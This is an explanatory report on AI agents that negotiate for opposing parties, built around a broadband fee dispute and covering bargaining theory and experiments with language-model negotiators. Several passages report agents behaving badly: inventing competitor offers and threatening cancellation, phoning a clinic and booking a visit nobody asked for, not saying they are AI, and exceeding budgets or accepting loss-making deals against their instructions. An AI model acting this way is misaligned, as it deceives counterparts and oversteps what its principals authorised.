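# AI agents acting for opposing parties: negotiation, escalation and stability

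## When both sides send an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation by taking actions such as sending messages, filling in forms or making telephone calls. Most agents now run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Firms use agents to answer customers, and since the autumn of 2026 millions of consumers have had their own. When a customer's agent contacts a firm's agent, two machines negotiate for clients whose interests conflict. People have long sent lawyers and brokers to bargain for them, and much of what economists know about that practice applies to AI agents too. But AI agents cost very little to run, do not tire and can repeat a call a minute later.

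A customer ends her broadband contract and finds a $120 cancellation fee on the final bill. She pays it but believes the firm had no right to charge it, so she tells her AI agent to get the money back. The agent phones the firm, and the firm's AI agent answers. This dispute is invented, but most of what happens in it resembles calls that companies and reporters have described. The worked examples from here on all use it.

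### The call, step by step

Getting connected is the slow part for the customer's side. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works out which business to call, finds the number and chooses which details to share. It then dials, navigates the phone menu and waits on hold, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) describes a call, which a Meta employee recreated online, in which Muse waited 15 minutes to ask a Volvo dealership about an appointment. Muse named the person it was calling for but did not explicitly say that it was an AI. Many businesses hang up on Muse because they worry about spam and are generally frustrated with bots, according to Tom's Guide.

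Next the firm's agent has to establish whose account the call is about. It asks for a name, an account number and perhaps the answer to a security question, and many real calls get no further. Business Insider has reported on AI callers, and the Greek news site Newmoney describes its findings at length. Such calls often come from a number other than the one on file, and the caller's agent may lack the personal details needed to answer security questions. 세계일보's *인간상담사에게 한숨쉬며 전화 안끊는 'AI비서'…악성민원인 등극* describes how a reporter in South Korea had an agent call a mobile operator about changing tariffs. The operator's employee said the customer would have to call personally, but the agent kept asking questions, and the call lasted about nine minutes.

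Even when the firm knows who the customer is, it may not know whether she sent this agent or what the agent may agree to for her, so proof of authority is a separate step. Stošić (2026), in *When AI agents act on behalf of customers*, a guide from the contact-centre software company Avaya, points out that permission to speak for someone does not necessarily include permission to make the decisions involved.

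Suppose the customer's agent passes both tests. It then says that the customer gave the required notice, so the fee does not apply, and asks for $120 back. The firm's agent looks up the account and offers a $30 goodwill credit. The customer's agent declines and asks for $100. The two may settle after a few more exchanges, one side may refuse and the call end, or the firm's agent may pass the case to a human call handler. The agents may also deadlock, with both still talking and neither changing its position.

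In this report, "escalation" refers only to a sequence in which each side answers pressure by raising its own demands, pressure or spending. Contact centres often use the word for an AI system passing a case to a person, which this report calls a "handover". If the customer's agent responds to a refusal by threatening a complaint, and the firm's agent then withdraws its $30 offer, the exchange is escalating even if no person joins the call.

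### What the agents are and what their principals tell them

A language model takes text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes the next step, which may be a sentence to speak or a command to look up an account or issue a credit. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the whole text again. On the telephone, speech recognition transcribes the other party's words and a synthetic voice reads out the replies, though some newer models handle sound directly. The words of the counterpart, the agent on the other side, therefore end up in the same text as the agent's own instructions, which causes much of what can go wrong between two agents.

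Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that sends it. In the fee dispute, the principals are the customer and the firm. An agent's mandate is the set of goals, limits and instructions its principal gives it. The customer might tell their agent to recover the $120, accept nothing under $40, check with them before taking less than the full sum, give the account number but no bank details, and not sign up for anything new. The firm might tell its agent to refund fees charged in error, go no higher than $90 where the facts are unclear, and hand over any case in which the caller mentions a lawyer.

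Commercial products already let users set such terms. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, come with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. OpenAI also sells firms Presence, a product for building customer-service agents. The company deploying the agent decides which actions it can take, when it needs approval and when a person should step in, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Presence for Enterprise AI Agents*.

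No principal foresees everything, so instructions leave gaps that agents fill. *왜 시키지도 않은 전화를…선 넘는 'AI 비서'*, a report by 홍 for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, describes a woman who asked an agent only to find a nearby clinic for her boyfriend. The agent phoned a clinic to book him an appointment, although he had not wanted it to call anyone. When it learned that the clinic took no bookings, it asked about the waiting time and promised to send him that same morning.

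An agent given a single goal can also pursue it too aggressively. For Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025), a reporter set up an agent with a cloned voice and told it only to get a lower internet bill. The agent made up cheaper offers from competitors and repeatedly threatened to cancel. After five minutes without success, it asked for a transfer to someone who could get the job done. The reporter ended the call early, afraid that the agent would cancel a connection the household needed.

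### What the two sides are dividing

That agent bargained as if its principal would lose nothing by walking away, which was false. The disagreement outcome is what each side is left with if the parties reach no deal, and a sensible mandate starts from it.

In the fee dispute, suppose the customer will contest the charge through her bank if the call fails. She has an even chance of recovering the whole $120, which is worth $60 on average, and the paperwork takes $20 worth of her time. The firm expects to lose the same $60 and to spend another $30 on staff time and bank charges.

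| If there is no deal | Customer | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of the bank dispute | +$60 | −$60 |
| Cost of pursuing or answering it | −$20 | −$30 |
| Disagreement outcome | +$40 | −$90 |

A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. The customer would accept a refund as low as $40, and the firm would pay as much as $90. Any refund between those amounts leaves both better off than the bank dispute would. The firm's opening offer of $30 was too low for the customer, and her agent's opening request for $100 was too high for the firm.

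The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, here $90 − $40 = $50. This is the sum of the $20 and $30 that the two sides save by not fighting through the bank. If the refund is *r* dollars, the customer gains *r* − 40 and the firm gains 90 − *r*. Each side gains $25 from a $65 refund, while an $85 refund leaves the customer with a gain of $45 and the firm with $5.

The position of the range depends on the disagreement outcomes. If the customer has a one-in-six chance with the bank instead of an even one, her expected refund drops to $20, her disagreement outcome falls to zero, and the firm's loss falls to $50. The surplus is still $50, but the range has moved down by $40, so a refund of $65 is now above it. The agents will therefore spend much of the call arguing about notice periods and the small print, because these affect what would happen at the bank and neither agent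 knows the other's limit.

### Teams of agents, and agents that deal with people

Much research and product design concerns several agents that serve one principal. Engadget reported, for example, that OpenAI envisions giving users control of teams of Dots. These agents can share all their information, and if they work against each other, that is a mistake someone can fix. In the fee dispute, by contrast, each agent has good reason to keep its limit private, and fixing the software can't remove the conflict, because it is between the customer and the firm.

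An agent may also face a person. In debt collection, for example, the start-up Altur uses AI agents to place over 2.5 million calls a month to debtors, according to Futurism's *Debt Collectors Are Being Replaced With AI Agents*. Customers also use agents to call firms, and most of the calls that reporters and companies have described in detail reached a human call handler. Even so, these calls are the best available evidence of how customers' agents behave on a real telephone line.

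In the most telling example, a claims worker at a California insurance company told Business Insider that she takes several calls a shift from the same AI agent, which works for a law firm specialising in accidents. According to the second of two Newmoney articles on the report, she has to ask whether the airbags opened, whether the driver was working for Uber and whether the client prefers a particular repair shop. The agent does not have all the answers. It becomes more and more insistent, repeats that it has already told her it does not know, and tries to stay on the line until a colleague joins, but none ever does. In Newmoney's first article, the agent asks the questions, which fits a claims call less well. Her employer requires her to stay on the line for as long as the agent responds, which can take about five minutes.

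Nobody gains from those five minutes. The worker would presumably be glad to cut them short if her employer let her. A firm's agent in her place would have no such inclination, and the two machines could go on for much longer unless its mandate specified when to stop. She also says the insurer uses another AI system to score its staff for empathy. That system sometimes marks her down for being unhelpful to the caller, and she often corrects those scores by hand.

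### Who makes such calls, and how many

Many large firms have already automated part of their customer service. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Microsoft, Uber and Hyatt use automated chat and phone systems for work that people used to do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026). OpenAI claims that Presence resolves 75% of the calls to its own English-language support line without a person, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails* (2026). Call handlers at South Korea's national health insurer have complained about AI callers. The insurer has also introduced an AI answering system with 300 lines, according to 이's *건보공단, 인공지능 기반 대국민 서비스 개선·내부 행정 혁신…인공지능 전환(AX)에 속도*. An AI agent calling the insurer could therefore reach another AI agent.

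Muse has spread faster among consumers than any other agent. Meta told NPR that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half (*AI agents can save you money*, WQCS, 2026). A retired technology worker in Houston had Muse cancel one subscription by phone and negotiate another down, saving him about $500 a year. Far fewer than 10 million people can do the same, because phone calls are available only to paying subscribers, from $20 a month, and Muse can call only businesses in the United States. Grok Bot, which Elon Musk announced in October, also calls businesses for paying subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*.

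OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. It lists no calls to firms, so a Dot would more likely pursue the $120 through the firm's website than by phone. The founder of Wajo, a smaller service, told CBS News in *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that customers use its agent to negotiate healthcare costs, with human assistants on call because the systems are "still very hybrid".

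Companies that call on behalf of many clients seem to make more of the AI calls to contact centres than consumers' own agents do, though calls from consumers' agents are rising. James Bednar, a vice president at TTEC, which runs contact centres for other firms, told Business Insider that a significant share of the AI calls TTEC handles are basic dealings between businesses, such as a small medical practice asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In a podcast that 1to1 Media transcribed, he also mentioned healthcare payers, whose agents call to confirm a patient's benefits. Services that cut bills or cancel subscriptions for a fee have also begun to replace their human negotiators with AI.

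The podcast also has the fullest account of a successful negotiation. Bednar's colleague Alfredo Rizzo described an agent that rang about a customer's loan, answered every security question and bargained with a call handler for 20 minutes. It obtained a payment plan, a settlement below the sum owed and a promise not to refer the customer to the credit bureaus. This is probably the call that Scott (2026), in *The Inversion*, attributes to Kickoff, a debt advisory service with over a million consumers. Both accounts come from TTEC staff, and Scott's article is a sponsored post, so the story is best read as an example of what an agent can do when a negotiation goes well.

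Reliable figures are scarce. Business Insider found that AI callers still make up a small share of all calls, and a worker at a large credit card company called them relatively rare. In the most widely quoted statistic, from a February and March survey of 3,566 customers by the research company Gartner (2026), customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. But only 7% had used a company chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact, according to a later release from Gartner (2026), which puts outside tools at roughly one contact in five. Stošić quotes another Gartner figure, that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them, rising to 74% among business customers. Those tasks need not involve contacting the company, however, and Gartner (2026) noted in August that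 customers still come to the company when they need to transact or reach their account details.

Companies that have counted transactions by agents have found very few. Customers booked 320 million Uber rides in the week of Halloween 2026, and agents booked four, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*. But booking a ride takes only about 50 seconds, so delegating it saves little time. The case for sending an agent is much stronger when disputing a fee, which can take an afternoon.

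Forecasts of AI callers far exceed the numbers reported so far, and they tend to come from companies with something to sell. TTEC Digital, which offers workshops on preparing for AI callers, expects wide adoption before 2028. In *Who's Really Calling?*, another sponsored post, Scott (2026) tells contact centres to prepare for a future in which most incoming contacts may not be human. That may turn out to be right, but no reported figure is close to a majority.

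Businesses were delegating negotiations with each other to software before any of these consumer products existed. In 2021, Walmart began using software from Pactum to negotiate discounts and payment terms with smaller suppliers, whom its buyers had little time for. People at the suppliers typed the replies. A supplier that uses its own agent to reply is in the same position as the customer with the $120 fee, usually with much more money at stake.

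## Bargaining through a delegate: the theory

Economists usually analyse such a negotiation by asking which side loses less by waiting. Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) describes two players dividing a pie. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. This can continue indefinitely, but both players lose by waiting. In the best-known version of the model, each player has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of a deal's value left after one round of delay. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 regards $100 in the next round as worth $90 now, and a more patient player has a higher discount factor.

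The cancellation fee fits this model if we leave out the bank dispute for now and assume that a payment company holds the $120 until the two sides agree how to split it, and that neither gets anything if they never agree. Each refusal means another call on another day.

### Who gets what when the agents take turns

The customer's agent proposes first. Let d1 be its discount factor and d2 that of the firm's agent. Let x be the share that the customer's agent keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the firm's agent keeps when it proposes. The firm's agent can always refuse and collect y one round later, which is worth d2·y to it today. The customer's agent therefore offers exactly d2·y and keeps the rest:

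x = 1 − d2·y

When the firm's agent proposes, the same reasoning gives y = 1 − d1·x. Putting this into the first equation gives x = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

With both discount factors at 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. The customer's agent asks for $63.16 and leaves the firm $56.84. If the firm's agent refused, it could keep $63.16 in the next round, but that is worth only 0.9 × $63.16 = $56.84 today, so it has no reason to refuse.

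This derivation assumes that the shares stay the same from round to round. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves that no other outcome is possible if each side does what is best for it at every point in the game. Without that condition, any split could last. Both agents might insist for ever on $100 for the customer and $20 for the firm, and neither could gain by changing its own behaviour alone. But if the firm expects $20 in the next round, that is worth $18 to it now, so it should accept $19. A person would probably do so, but an agent strictly instructed to refuse anything under $20 would not.

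### An agent more patient than its principal

Suppose each principal can set its agent's discount factor to either 0.9 or 0.99, and each agent knows both settings. The formula gives these divisions of the $120:

| Customer's agent (proposes first) | Firm's agent | Customer gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $63.16 | $56.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | $110.09 | $9.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | $11.01 | $108.99 |
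| 0.99 | 0.99 | $60.30 | $59.70 |

The customer and the firm each do better with the patient agent, whatever the other chooses. When both choose it, the customer's gain of almost $47 disappears and the split returns to nearly half each. The customer ends up $3 worse off than at the start, because proposing first is less of an advantage when both sides are more patient. If both sides have discount factor d, the proposer gets 1/(1 + d) of the total, which approaches one half as d approaches 1.

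The split depends mainly on how the two sides' losses from waiting compare. In the second row, the customer's agent loses 1% per round and the firm's agent 10%, and they divide the money roughly ten to one in the customer's favour. Faster rounds alone would not remove this advantage. If rounds were a hundred times faster, with losses of 0.01% and 0.1%, the customer would still get about $109. Rubinstein also studied players who pay a fixed cost for every round. In that case, a first proposer with the lower cost takes all the money, even if the costs differ by only a cent.

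In the bank dispute, if delay shrinks the $50 surplus from settling rather than going to the bank, the refunds for the four rows are about $66, $86, $45 and $65.

None of this changes the customer's own patience. She may still lose a tenth of the refund's value with every extra call, while her agent bargains as if she lost a hundredth. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, call the rate at which the principal actually loses by waiting "economic patience" and the figure in the agent's prompt "strategic patience". In Rubinstein's model, one number represents both. The two can differ with language-model agents, because a round of bargaining takes seconds while the principal's losses depend on things like human review and approvals. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the instructed figure affected the division more than anything else they varied. They tested one principal's choice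 at a time and did not test what happens when both choose, as in the table's game.

Commercial mandates rarely contain a discount factor, but an instruction such as "there is no hurry, never take the first offer" has much the same effect.

A customer who bargains through a delegate more patient than she is avoids losses from delay only if the other side gives in at once. If each refusal reduces the refund's value to her by a tenth, a $110 refund is worth about $65 to her after five refusals. After six, it is worth less than the $63 she could have had immediately.

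### Tying an agent's hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) had already argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. For example, a buyer might value a house at $20,000 but send an agent authorized to pay at most $16,000. If the seller knows the limit, and knows that the board that could raise it can't meet for months, the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

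The same tactic works in a refund dispute. Suppose the customer would accept anything above $40 and the firm would pay up to $90. If the firm gives its agent a ceiling of $45 and the customer's agent knows that nobody can raise it during the dispute, the customer should take the $45. She could do the same by giving her own agent a floor of $85. If both principals do this, no refund satisfies both mandates, so the dispute goes to the bank and they lose the $50 surplus. Schelling described the same danger in bargaining by letter, where each side may have signed a binding offer before the other's arrives.

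An agent's own interests can also strengthen its principal's bargaining position. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. For the same reason, a bill-cutting service that handles thousands of disputes may be more convincing than a customer disputing one $120 fee.

John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied this idea, now called strategic delegation, to firms whose owners leave decisions to managers. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. If both managers pursue profit alone, each firm sells 40 units and earns $1,600. If one owner openly rewards the manager for sales volume as well, the most profitable bonus leads that manager to sell 60 units. The rival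 cuts back to 30, and the first firm earns $1,800. But if each owner offers the bonus that is most profitable given the other's, each firm sells 48 units and earns only $1,152, so both owners are worse off than if neither had offered a bonus. In the patience game, by contrast, the two sides end up near where they began.

Mandates that both sides can see need not be aggressive. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites 1991 work by Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai on games played through delegates. Even in a game played only once, delegation can support a range of outcomes that direct play would not. One side might, for example, give its delegate a mandate to settle at $65 if the other side's mandate is to do the same, and otherwise to hold out for $85.

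### Secret and changeable prompts

All this works only if the other side observes or infers the mandate. Prompts are usually secret, and a principal can rewrite one in a minute. An agent can say that its mandate doesn't allow it to concede, but an agent with complete freedom can say the same thing.

Suppose the customer sets her agent's discount factor to 0.99 and the firm's agent still assumes it is 0.9. Her agent's demand for $110 would leave the firm about $10. The firm's agent calculates that it can refuse, propose next and keep $63, worth $57 today. So it refuses, and the hidden instruction delays agreement without gaining the customer anything.

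Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, worked out when this objection holds. If the other player can't see a contract, changing it can't change what that player does, so the principal has no strategic reason to make the agent behave differently from how the principal would. Katz showed that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments, meaning they cannot produce new equilibrium outcomes, if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of getting an agent to do its job and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically fail, and that a term meant only to control the agent can then also commit the agent in its dealings with outsiders.

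A refund cap is a plausible example. A firm worried that callers will talk its agent into absurd refunds may have its payment software block anything over $45, perhaps without thinking about bargaining. But a customer's agent that knows such caps are common has a reason to believe this one is real, even though it can't see the other agent's prompt.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also found situations in which delegation benefits the principal even though the other side can't observe it. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent instructions or incentives, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to find out. Repetition probably helps the firm most. Its agent may answer thousands of calls under one mandate, and a service that places many of those calls can estimate the cap from the results. A single customer has no such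 record, though the default behaviour of a product like Muse could become known in the same way.

The objection that prompts are easy to change is harder to answer. Schelling's ideal messenger cannot be reached until time runs out, whereas a customer's AI agent can text her during a call. A counterpart that knows this will tell the agent to ask her for a new limit. Schelling noticed a similar weakness when a buyer bets $5,000 that he won't ever pay more than $16,000, since the seller can offer the other bettor a small sum to cancel the bet. A limit is therefore only as firm as the procedure for changing it. On a call, a cap that takes a manager's approval and a week's wait to raise is more credible than one the customer can raise by tapping her phone.

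In their experiments, Liang and Xu told each agent both discount factors, so their results concern patience that the counterpart can see. Most real prompts are hidden from the counterpart.

### Why agreement is immediate in the model and slow in life

In Rubinstein's model, the responder accepts the first proposal. Each agent knows how much money there is, how patient the other is and what the rules are. The proposer can therefore calculate the least the responder will accept, and offers it immediately because waiting would shrink what they divide.

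Even without secrets, delay is possible if the parties can hurt or help each other while they talk. In Busch and Wen's (1995) *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players' payoffs in each round without a deal come from a separate game between them. The model can have several equilibria, some with delay. In a fee dispute, the firm might add late charges between calls, and the customer might post bad reviews.

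Commitment can also delay agreement. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, follows Schelling in treating a commitment as a position that is costly to abandon, and both sides try to establish one. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, but there are also equilibria with delay.

In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always brings a greater risk that the talks break down. In a simple version with the $50 surplus, each side's share is proportional to its toughness, and each unit of toughness on either side adds one percentage point to the risk of breakdown. If both choose 1, each expects $24.50, but one side could then raise its toughness to 9 and expect $40.50. The two stop raising their toughness only when both have reached 25, where half of all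 calls fail and each side expects $12.50.

Private information is the more general reason for delay. Suppose a customer would take any refund and could get $30 today, but the firm gives $80 to customers who won't take less. She will pretend to be one of them unless the $80 comes so late that it is worth less to her than $30 now. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, that takes ten rounds. At 0.99 it takes 98. Refusing offers can show that a customer really won't take less, but the more patient the agents are, the longer they have to refuse to show it. The war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to quit, is a starker version of this problem.

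### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Private information sometimes prevents a deal. An example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), fits the fee dispute if we treat the customer as selling her claim to the firm. Either she will accept any refund or she needs at least $80. The firm will pay either up to $100 or no more than $20. Each side knows its own limit and thinks the other's two possible limits are equally likely. A deal is worthwhile in three of the four cases, the exception being when she needs $80 and the firm will pay only $20.

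Suppose a mediator asks both sides for their limits and splits the difference. If the firm is honest, an honest customer who would accept anything gets either $10 or $50, an average of $30. If she claims to need $80, she gets $90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $45. She does better by lying, and so would a firm willing to pay $100. In one equilibrium, each side exaggerates with probability 0.6 when it has room to compromise. Only 36% of disputes then end in a deal, although 75% could.

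A better plan makes exaggeration riskier. When exactly one side reports a hard limit, the mediator arranges a deal at that limit with probability 5/6 and otherwise sends both away. When neither does, the refund is $50. The flexible customer now expects $33.33 whether she lies or not, so she has no reason to lie. Myerson showed that no other plan loses fewer worthwhile deals, but this one still loses one in nine. It also needs a mediator who keeps the reports confidential, which two agents talking directly don't have. If the customer learned that the firm had admitted it would pay $100, she would claim to need $80 and expect $66.67 instead of $50.

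Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general result. Let the seller's and buyer's values be independent, let each have a positive probability density over an interval, and let the two intervals overlap. Then no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions without money from outside:

- honest reporting is each side's best choice if the other is honest;
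- neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- a trade happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.

The first condition is less restrictive than it looks, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game, even one in which the parties lie, has the same outcomes as some procedure in which honesty is best. The density requirement does matter. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 secures every worthwhile trade. The parties must also be uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile at all. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes this condition in a summary of the theorem. If both sides knew that the customer would take $50 and the firm would pay it, they could settle at $50 whatever their exact limits were.

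Now suppose that each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $120. Both agents name a figure at the same time, and if the firm's is higher, they settle halfway between. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that one equilibrium of this game achieves the largest total gain that any rules allow. In it, a customer who would accept as little as $40 asks for $56.67, a firm that would pay up to $90 offers $70, and they settle at $63.33. But if the customer's limit were $70, she would ask for $76.67 and the call would fail, even though a deal would have gained the two sides $20 in total.

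The parties reach a deal only when their limits leave at least $30 to divide. This loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gains, because the deals that fail have the least to divide. An outsider could make every worthwhile deal possible by paying the parties $20 per dispute, which equals their average gain per dispute if every worthwhile deal were made.

The theorem covers every set of rules, so agents can't get around it just by talking faster or calculating better. Two agents that always revealed their true limits could get around it, but each principal would then be tempted to send an agent that lied.

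## Experiments on deals, delay and unequal agents

In Rubinstein's model, two bargainers who know everything about each other settle in the first round. Liang and Xu tested how close language-model agents come to this when one side knows something the other doesn't. One agent plays a manufacturer selling stock to a shop, played by the other. Each unit costs $30 to make, and the shop can resell it for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The manufacturer considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, along with a written message, for at most ten rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing.

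The best contract creates about $2,160 of expected profit to divide when demand is high, and about $960 when it is low. Some deal is therefore always worthwhile, and both agents know it, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out full agreement. The buyer's private information about demand can still cause delay, because a buyer who expects high demand pays less if the seller believes demand is low.

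Liang and Xu used an equilibrium of this game, which describes how two perfectly rational bargainers would play, as their benchmark. If the buyer proposes first, its offer reveals whether its demand is high or low, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller proposes first, a buyer with high demand accepts, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer in the second round. Bargaining in the benchmark lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

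### Nearly always a deal, but a slow one

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and ranged from older, cheaper models such as GPT-4o-mini to the flagships GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in all, but their main results come from 2,160 in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. These covered 16 combinations of demand, first proposer and discount factors.

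The agents agreed in 98.9% of these negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average. The agents lost 21% of the possible surplus to delay when both had a discount factor of 0.9, and 34% when the buyer's was only 0.4. Including failed deals and badly chosen contracts, they lost between 25% and 39% in total, whereas perfectly rational players would have lost less than 5%.

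Whether this loss would occur in practice depends on how much each extra round reduces the value of a deal. Liang and Xu chose the discount factors themselves and treat the result as a stress test. Two agents can exchange three offers within a minute, so the customer would lose almost nothing from extra rounds on a single call about the $120 fee. The customer would lose far more if each round meant another call or a week's wait for a manager's approval.

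Sellers' opening offers cause part of the delay. A rational seller would make a first offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. The models instead proposed about 60 units, the average of the two possible demands, and then needed more rounds to find out whether the buyer's demand was high or low.

The stronger models were also slower. Flagships took 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9% of the surplus before discounting, while each provider's older models took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. After Liang and Xu discounted for delay, both groups kept about 65%. Qwen3-Max was the slowest and kept only 51%, less than any of the older models. The older Gemini-2.5-Flash kept the most, at 79%.

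Most commercial mandates don't state a discount factor. When Liang and Xu left it out of the prompt, the agents negotiated for an average of 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, and their contracts were about as good.

### What instructed patience changes

Patience affected how the surplus was divided much more than its size. Buyers received 71% of the surplus when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when the factors were swapped. The benchmark shares for rational bargainers are 91% and 13%. In the fee dispute, which has a $50 surplus, swapping the factors would move about $15 from one side to the other, compared with $39 for rational bargainers. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the benchmark, and which agent proposed first made little difference.

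Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares. But the four factors in that calculation together explain only about 15% of the total variation. The rest includes chance and differences between providers, which were not among the four.

Telling an agent to be more patient did not always earn its principal more. In one set of runs, Liang and Xu varied the discount factor in one agent's prompt, kept its counterpart's at 0.9, and calculated the principal's earnings using the principal's true discount factor. If the principal really lost 10% of the value per round, every model earned most as a seller when told 0.9, the highest setting tried. As buyers, five of the nine models earned more with a less patient setting, which Rubinstein's formula doesn't predict. If the principal lost 30% per round, seven of the nine earned more as sellers when the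 prompt overstated their patience at 0.9. For buyers, the best setting again depended on the model.

A firm or customer who tells an agent to be as patient as possible could therefore end up worse off, depending on the role and the model. The gains from tuning are probably somewhat smaller than they look, because Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results and ran only 15 negotiations per setting in each condition.

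### Deals an agent should have refused

Liang and Xu instructed every agent in their experiment to reject contracts that would lose money for its principal. The providers' older models still made such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. Nearly all of these deals came from two models that don't reason at length before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The rate was only 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does reason at length.

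In about four-fifths of the bad contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. A buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand, while a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs. A separate program that calculates each side's profit before the contract takes effect would catch bad contracts of either kind. The flagships' clean record holds only for negotiations between copies of the same model. When flagships from different providers met, Qwen3-Max as seller agreed to three loss-making contracts in 1,440 negotiations.

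Agents make similar errors when they negotiate consumer purchases. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses, and used 50 of them in their main experiment. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had a budget that it was not supposed to reveal unless necessary. Nine models played both roles against each other and against themselves, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

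Each product had five budgets. A Toyota Camry, for example, had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The highest budget was 20% above retail, about $32,400. The next three were the retail price, the midpoint between retail and cost, and the cost itself. The lowest was 20% below cost, about $17,300. With that budget, no price could satisfy both mandates, so the agents should have ended the talks without a deal.

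Some made one anyway:

| Model | Buyer exceeded budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

These rates understate the risk for a customer with little to spend, because they average over all five budgets and no buyer exceeded the two highest. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the midpoint budget in 18.7% of cases and the lowest in 20.2%, according to *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, an analysis of the experiment by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of an agent with a $500 budget that bought an iPhone for $900,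 discounted from about $1,000.

Large budgets sometimes led GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models to pay more than the retail price, even though that price was available to them. Often, the seller asked about the budget early in the conversation, the buyer answered, the seller based its price on the answer, and the buyer accepted.

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept any price they could afford. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets, so users with large budgets paid about 10% more for the same products. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a Camry buyer who respects the midpoint budget can't complete a purchase at less than a 10% discount, while one with more money can. Schelling's buyer with a $16,000 limit benefits in the same way, at the risk of losing the house. But many agents also stopped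 bargaining once an offer came within budget, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. Similarly, a customer who tells her agent that she would accept $40 of her $120 might get only $40.

Deadlock, in which the agents used all 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal, was most common when a weaker buyer model had a low budget. It happened most with Qwen2.5-7B. These buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. The experiment didn't charge for the extra rounds, whereas a real firm would pay for the telephone line and the computing.

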